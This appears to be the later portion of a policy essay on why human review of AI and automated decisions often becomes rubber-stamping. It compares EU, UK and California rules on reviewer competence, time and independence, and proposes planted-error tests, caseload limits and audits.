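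The lawyers who filed invented citations fit this pattern less well. Many were working on a single brief, and they could have looked up the cited court decisions for free. They seem to have trusted a draft that looked finished, much as physicians accepted AI answers that came with a supporting source.

Like other court cases and scandals, these examples show how review fails but not how often. Even the database of invented citations can't show that. Its 1,492 American cases are a tiny fraction of the tens of millions that US courts receive each year, but it omits the inventions that nobody noticed and those that lawyers deleted before signing.

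Unlike most of what people sign, citations are easy to check later. Researchers could look up every case cited in a random sample of filed briefs to find what share of signed briefs still cite invented cases. To learn how many invented cases the signers had caught, they would also need the drafts. Law firms have those and could compare what the AI wrote with what the lawyer filed.

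## What AI laws ask of the human reviewer

In the foreclosure, debt and insurance cases, employers left signers with too little time and information to find errors. Newer laws on automated decisions deal with part of this problem. Most call for reviewers who understand the system and can overrule it, but none sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Some require human review. Others exempt an organisation from some duties if a person reviews the decision, which gives it a reason to provide the least review a court will accept.

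### Oversight as a duty

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, mostly concerns design. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

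Nearly all of Article 14's requirements concern what an overseer is able to do. A provider might meet them with a clear manual, a good screen and a working stop button, even if the overseer approves everything. The article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a strict court could interpret that as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors. No court has decided this, because the duty does not apply yet.

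Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support might include enough time, but the text does not mention time, and deployers are free to organise their own staff. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

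The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the European Union's July 2026 amendments left that wording unchanged. But the amendments weakened a broader duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support their staff's learning, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

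The Act's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The system's log must identify these people, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12*.

The two-person rule comes closer to requiring an independent check than any other law discussed here, but the two people are independent only of each other, because both know which face the system picked. Suppose each would accept a false match 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 36% of false matches. If the second person hears the first one's answer and goes along with nine in ten of the first one's mistakes, both will accept 54%. Their mistakes are probably related, because the system proposes a face that resembles the suspect's closely enough that it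 can fool both people.

The two-person rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are probably the main uses of the technology.

Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect need another kind of sign-off. Under Article 26, as published by the European Commission, they must ask a court, or an authority whose decisions a court can review, for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. The first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts is exempt. The article would not stop a judge from approving a request in 40 seconds, as some judges did in Utah.

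The duty to support staff's learning about AI already applies, but the duties specific to high-risk systems do not start before December 2027. Even then, the European Union exempts a system if the same type and model was on the market before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2029 could have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer if the tool first went on sale in November 2027. AI products change often, so many may lose the exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

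One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. A company that follows a published standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so whoever writes the standard on oversight will largely decide what "effectively" means. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, concerns the organisations writing these standards.

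Article 27 will require public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it, and to describe their human oversight. The European Commission opened a draft questionnaire for these assessments for comment on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the final version from December 2027.

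California requires human review in a narrower field. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other licensed health professional, competent in the clinical issues involved, must make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening any files does not meet this requirement. However, the rules set no minimum time for review, only deadlines for answering requests, which protect patients from delay but also give reviewers a reason to hurry.

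### Oversight as a way out

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

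Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by adding a human reviewer. European privacy regulators addressed this problem in their 2018 guidelines, which require the review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

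Two courts have since taken a similar view. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not established how qualified the staff were. The ruling is useful because it put the burden of proof on the company rather than the drivers.

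Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that gives banks a score for each loan applicant. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Like any low override rate, this is weak evidence of how carefully the banks checked the scores, but it is a reasonable basis for deciding who should answer to the applicant.

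The text of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed clarifying that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations come next, so the existing text still applies.

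The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the person, let them comment, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. These rules cover decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". The Act hardly defines that phrase, but it lets ministers do so later.

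The British approach relies more on review after a complaint than on review before the decision. This focuses reviewers on cases where somebody already suspects an error, but it does nothing for people who do not object. The US health insurer Cigna, for example, expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition of human involvement. From January 2027, its rules will cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. Those businesses must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and often let them opt out. These duties don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

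A reviewer who clicks "deny" without reading would fail that test. But each business decides, at least at first, whether its own reviewers pass. A business that wrongly thinks they do will not send the notices that might have prompted someone to complain.

Deployers cannot avoid the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by adding a human reviewer, so they have less reason to claim a reviewer they don't have. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission said that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

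| What the law specifies | EU AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | UK 2025 Act | California privacy rules | California insurer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 | May 2018 | Feb 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2025 |
| Competence | Yes | In guidelines | Not defined | Can interpret the output | Licensed, with clinical competence |
| Authority | Yes | In guidelines | Not defined | Yes | Yes |
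| Information | System's limits and how to read its output | All relevant data, in guidelines | Not defined | Output and other relevant information | Patient's history and doctor's recommendation |
| Minimum time | No | No | No | No | No |
| Independence | Two separate checks of biometric matches | No | No | No | No |
| Records | Logs for at least six months | General duty to show compliance | General duty to show compliance | Risk assessments | State can inspect the AI tool |
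| Test of the detection rate | No | No | No | No | No |

Competence and authority are the easiest requirements to write into a job description. Time and independence are harder to provide, and they affect whether a competent reviewer finds errors. A reviewer could have every quality these laws list and still accept nine in ten of the system's errors.

### What executives certify

Some AI laws require a named person to sign. The AI Act requires the provider of each high-risk system to draw up a signed declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The declaration must give the signer's name and function. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, which has criminal provisions, the Act sets no personal penalty for a false declaration.

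California's privacy rules require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to assess the risks to privacy. From April 2028, a senior executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the business did the assessments and that the information it submits about them is true. Colorado requires certain insurers that use algorithms and outside consumer data to have an officer attest every year that the company complies with the state's rules against unfair discrimination.

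None of these signers has to state that reviewers catch errors. A Californian executive could truthfully certify that a system's risk assessment was thorough even if the system's reviewers approve everything without reading it.

The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, explains that companies must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement addresses one common cause of rubber-stamping, a signer with no resources, but allocating a responsibility does not show that anyone has carried it out.

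Requiring an executive to sign off on compliance with the AI Act's oversight duties would probably do little by itself. In US financial reporting, more control problems emerged when outside auditors tested the controls, and regulators rarely charged executives over their certifications alone.

### Whether to require a reviewer at all

Ben Green, who researches governments' use of algorithms, thinks many of these rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight then makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

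Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then get to review that case before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments mostly support his doubts, but Allegheny County's call screeners overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, so his general claim about people is too strong. His proposal doesn't depend on that claim. If some reviewers catch most errors and others catch almost none, it makes sense for an agency to find out which kind it has before relying on them. It could run the algorithm on real cases for a few months without acting on the output, then test the reviewers on the results.

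One objection to requiring proof of good oversight is that nobody asks for such proof from the process the algorithm would replace. If caseworkers working alone get 15% of decisions wrong and a poorly supervised algorithm gets 8% wrong, the requirement could keep the worse process in place. The agency should have to show that the whole new arrangement works better than the old one, and evidence about its reviewers would be only part of that.

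Crootof, Kaminski and Price are less opposed to putting people in the loop. They criticise lawmakers for assuming that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. They want the law to state what the person is there to do and to regulate the person and machine as one system, as it does in older industries. For example, US law limits the hours that train crews work, because an exhausted driver is dangerous even with full authority over the train.

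The purpose of human oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is broad, but it concerns preventing harm, so testing whether overseers catch harmful outputs would fit it well. If the purpose were to give rejected applicants someone to talk to, a better test would be whether the reviewer can explain the decision and change it.

Others value human decision-makers for reasons mostly unrelated to error rates. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment too, and that a machine can never be in the defendant's position. On this view, human judges may be preferable even if they don't make fewer mistakes than a computer. People also have a practical interest in knowing whom to argue with and whom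 to hold responsible.

Accountability is a good reason to have a responsible person, but a poor reason to make someone approve every output. If that person can neither explain nor change the decision, they only give people someone to blame. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 benefit decisions a year. A clerk who spends three minutes approving each one needs 500 hours. If 5% of applicants appeal, the agency could give each of them half an hour with someone who has the file and can change the result, which would take 250 hours. The appeals would do more for accountability, but they wouldn't help people who never learn that they can object.

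Langer and colleagues examine how inspectors could check the human oversight that a law requires. They compare checklists with empirical tests and warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A company could design its oversight however it liked and explain afterwards why this was the best possible option. Small businesses, on the other hand, might avoid AI altogether for fear of breaking a rule that nobody can explain to them.

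Tests are harder to design when people disagree about the right answer. A wrong drug dose is easy to define, but fairness has several definitions that a system cannot always satisfy at once, so a tester would first have to choose one. The standard should specify the definition, so that people can argue about it, because a company that chooses its own will probably pick one it already meets.

### Rules that could produce real review

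Planting errors among real cases is the most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and airports already do this with fake weapons. If a deployer plants 200 errors among a year's cases and reviewers catch 70%, their true detection rate is probably within about 6 percentage points of that. Reviewing the planted cases takes about 13 hours at four minutes each. Writing them takes much longer, perhaps five weeks at an hour each.

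A company that writes its own test can make it easy, so an outsider should write it. The applicants should also be fictitious, because a real person could lose a job or a benefit if a planted error gets through. Planted errors work least well in tests for discrimination, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. Testers could instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in nationality or sex and compare the results across many pairs.

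Langer and colleagues ask how often a company should repeat its tests, and whether new software or new staff should trigger a retest. Planting a few errors every week would largely avoid these questions, since a fall in the detection rate would show up within months.

Having reviewers decide a case before they see the AI's output has more experimental support than most remedies, but it gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. If a case takes 12 minutes to decide alone and 4 minutes to check, deciding first adds over 1,300 hours across 10,000 cases. It is also impossible when no person could do the work unaided, such as comparing a face with millions of others.

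A law could require reviewers to decide a random 5% of cases without seeing the AI's answer, which would add only about 67 hours. Suppose they agree with the AI in 80% of those cases and in 95% of the cases where they can see its answer. The 15-point gap measures how much the AI influences them. Some of that influence is good because the AI is often right, so an expert would need to settle the hundred or so disagreements before anyone drew conclusions from the gap.

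A limit on reviewers' caseloads would have ruled out the worst practices in the court cases. Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims in two months, spending about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, they would have needed about 20,000 hours, or roughly 60 doctors working full time. Companies would object to the expense, and the objection would be partly fair where most cases are simple.

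The more serious objection is that reviewers with plenty of time may still not read. In Auckland, consultants in the less busy specialties looked at more medication charts, but individuals varied a great deal. A daily limit still seems better than a minimum time per case, which reviewers can meet by leaving a file open. A daily limit would also push the makers of AI agents to ask for approval only when it matters.

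A second expert could redo a small random sample of cases without seeing either the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. At half an hour each, reviewing 1,000 cases out of 100,000 would take 500 hours. Spreading those hours across all the cases would add 18 seconds of review to each, which would probably achieve nothing.

Inspecting a 1% sample leaves 99% of cases without a second look. It is also a poor way to find rare errors, since 1,000 sampled cases would contain only about two if 0.2% were wrong. It is much better at showing whether reviewers did the work, so, like audit inspections, it would preserve their incentive to check even as the AI improves. Inspectors would have to look at what reviewers opened and changed, because inspecting only their notes would mostly encourage longer ones.

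Audits of outcomes compare many decisions with what happened later, which is the only way to find some errors. An employer or lender could use a year's results to find bias in its hiring or lending tool. The main drawbacks are delay and the work of following people up. Outcomes are also missing for many of the people who matter most. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

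The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for auditing human review. US companies took an average of more than two years to announce a correction after a misstatement began, and it may take as long to discover a bad loan or a wrongly rejected job applicant. The logs should also include the AI's original output and the reviewer's change. Without the original, auditors would face the same problem as with Michigan's figures on false fraud accusations. Longer storage carries a privacy risk, though auditors could often work with records that leave out names.

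Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer that suspects a serious risk to suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. If reporting leads to a fine, the deployer may prefer not to look for risks. Research on disclosed weaknesses in company accounts suggests that this problem is real. If the fine for a hidden failure is €1 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, concealment costs €50,000 on average, so reporting must cost less than that to be worthwhile. The Act requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its own violation when they set a fine, but it does not promise a reduction.

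The US aviation regulator offers firmer protection. It generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The objection is that careless companies could escape penalties just by filing a report. A law could limit the protection to prompt reports of problems that the company then fixes, and still let victims claim compensation. It should also keep a penalty for failing to test, because otherwise a company could avoid both the fine and the report by not looking for problems.

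In the EU, much of this could happen without new legislation. The standard on oversight could require tests with planted errors. The European Union has told the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could recommend caseload limits and longer storage of logs. The draft questionnaire on fundamental rights could have deployers report their reviewers' measured detection rate or state that they have not measured it. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027.
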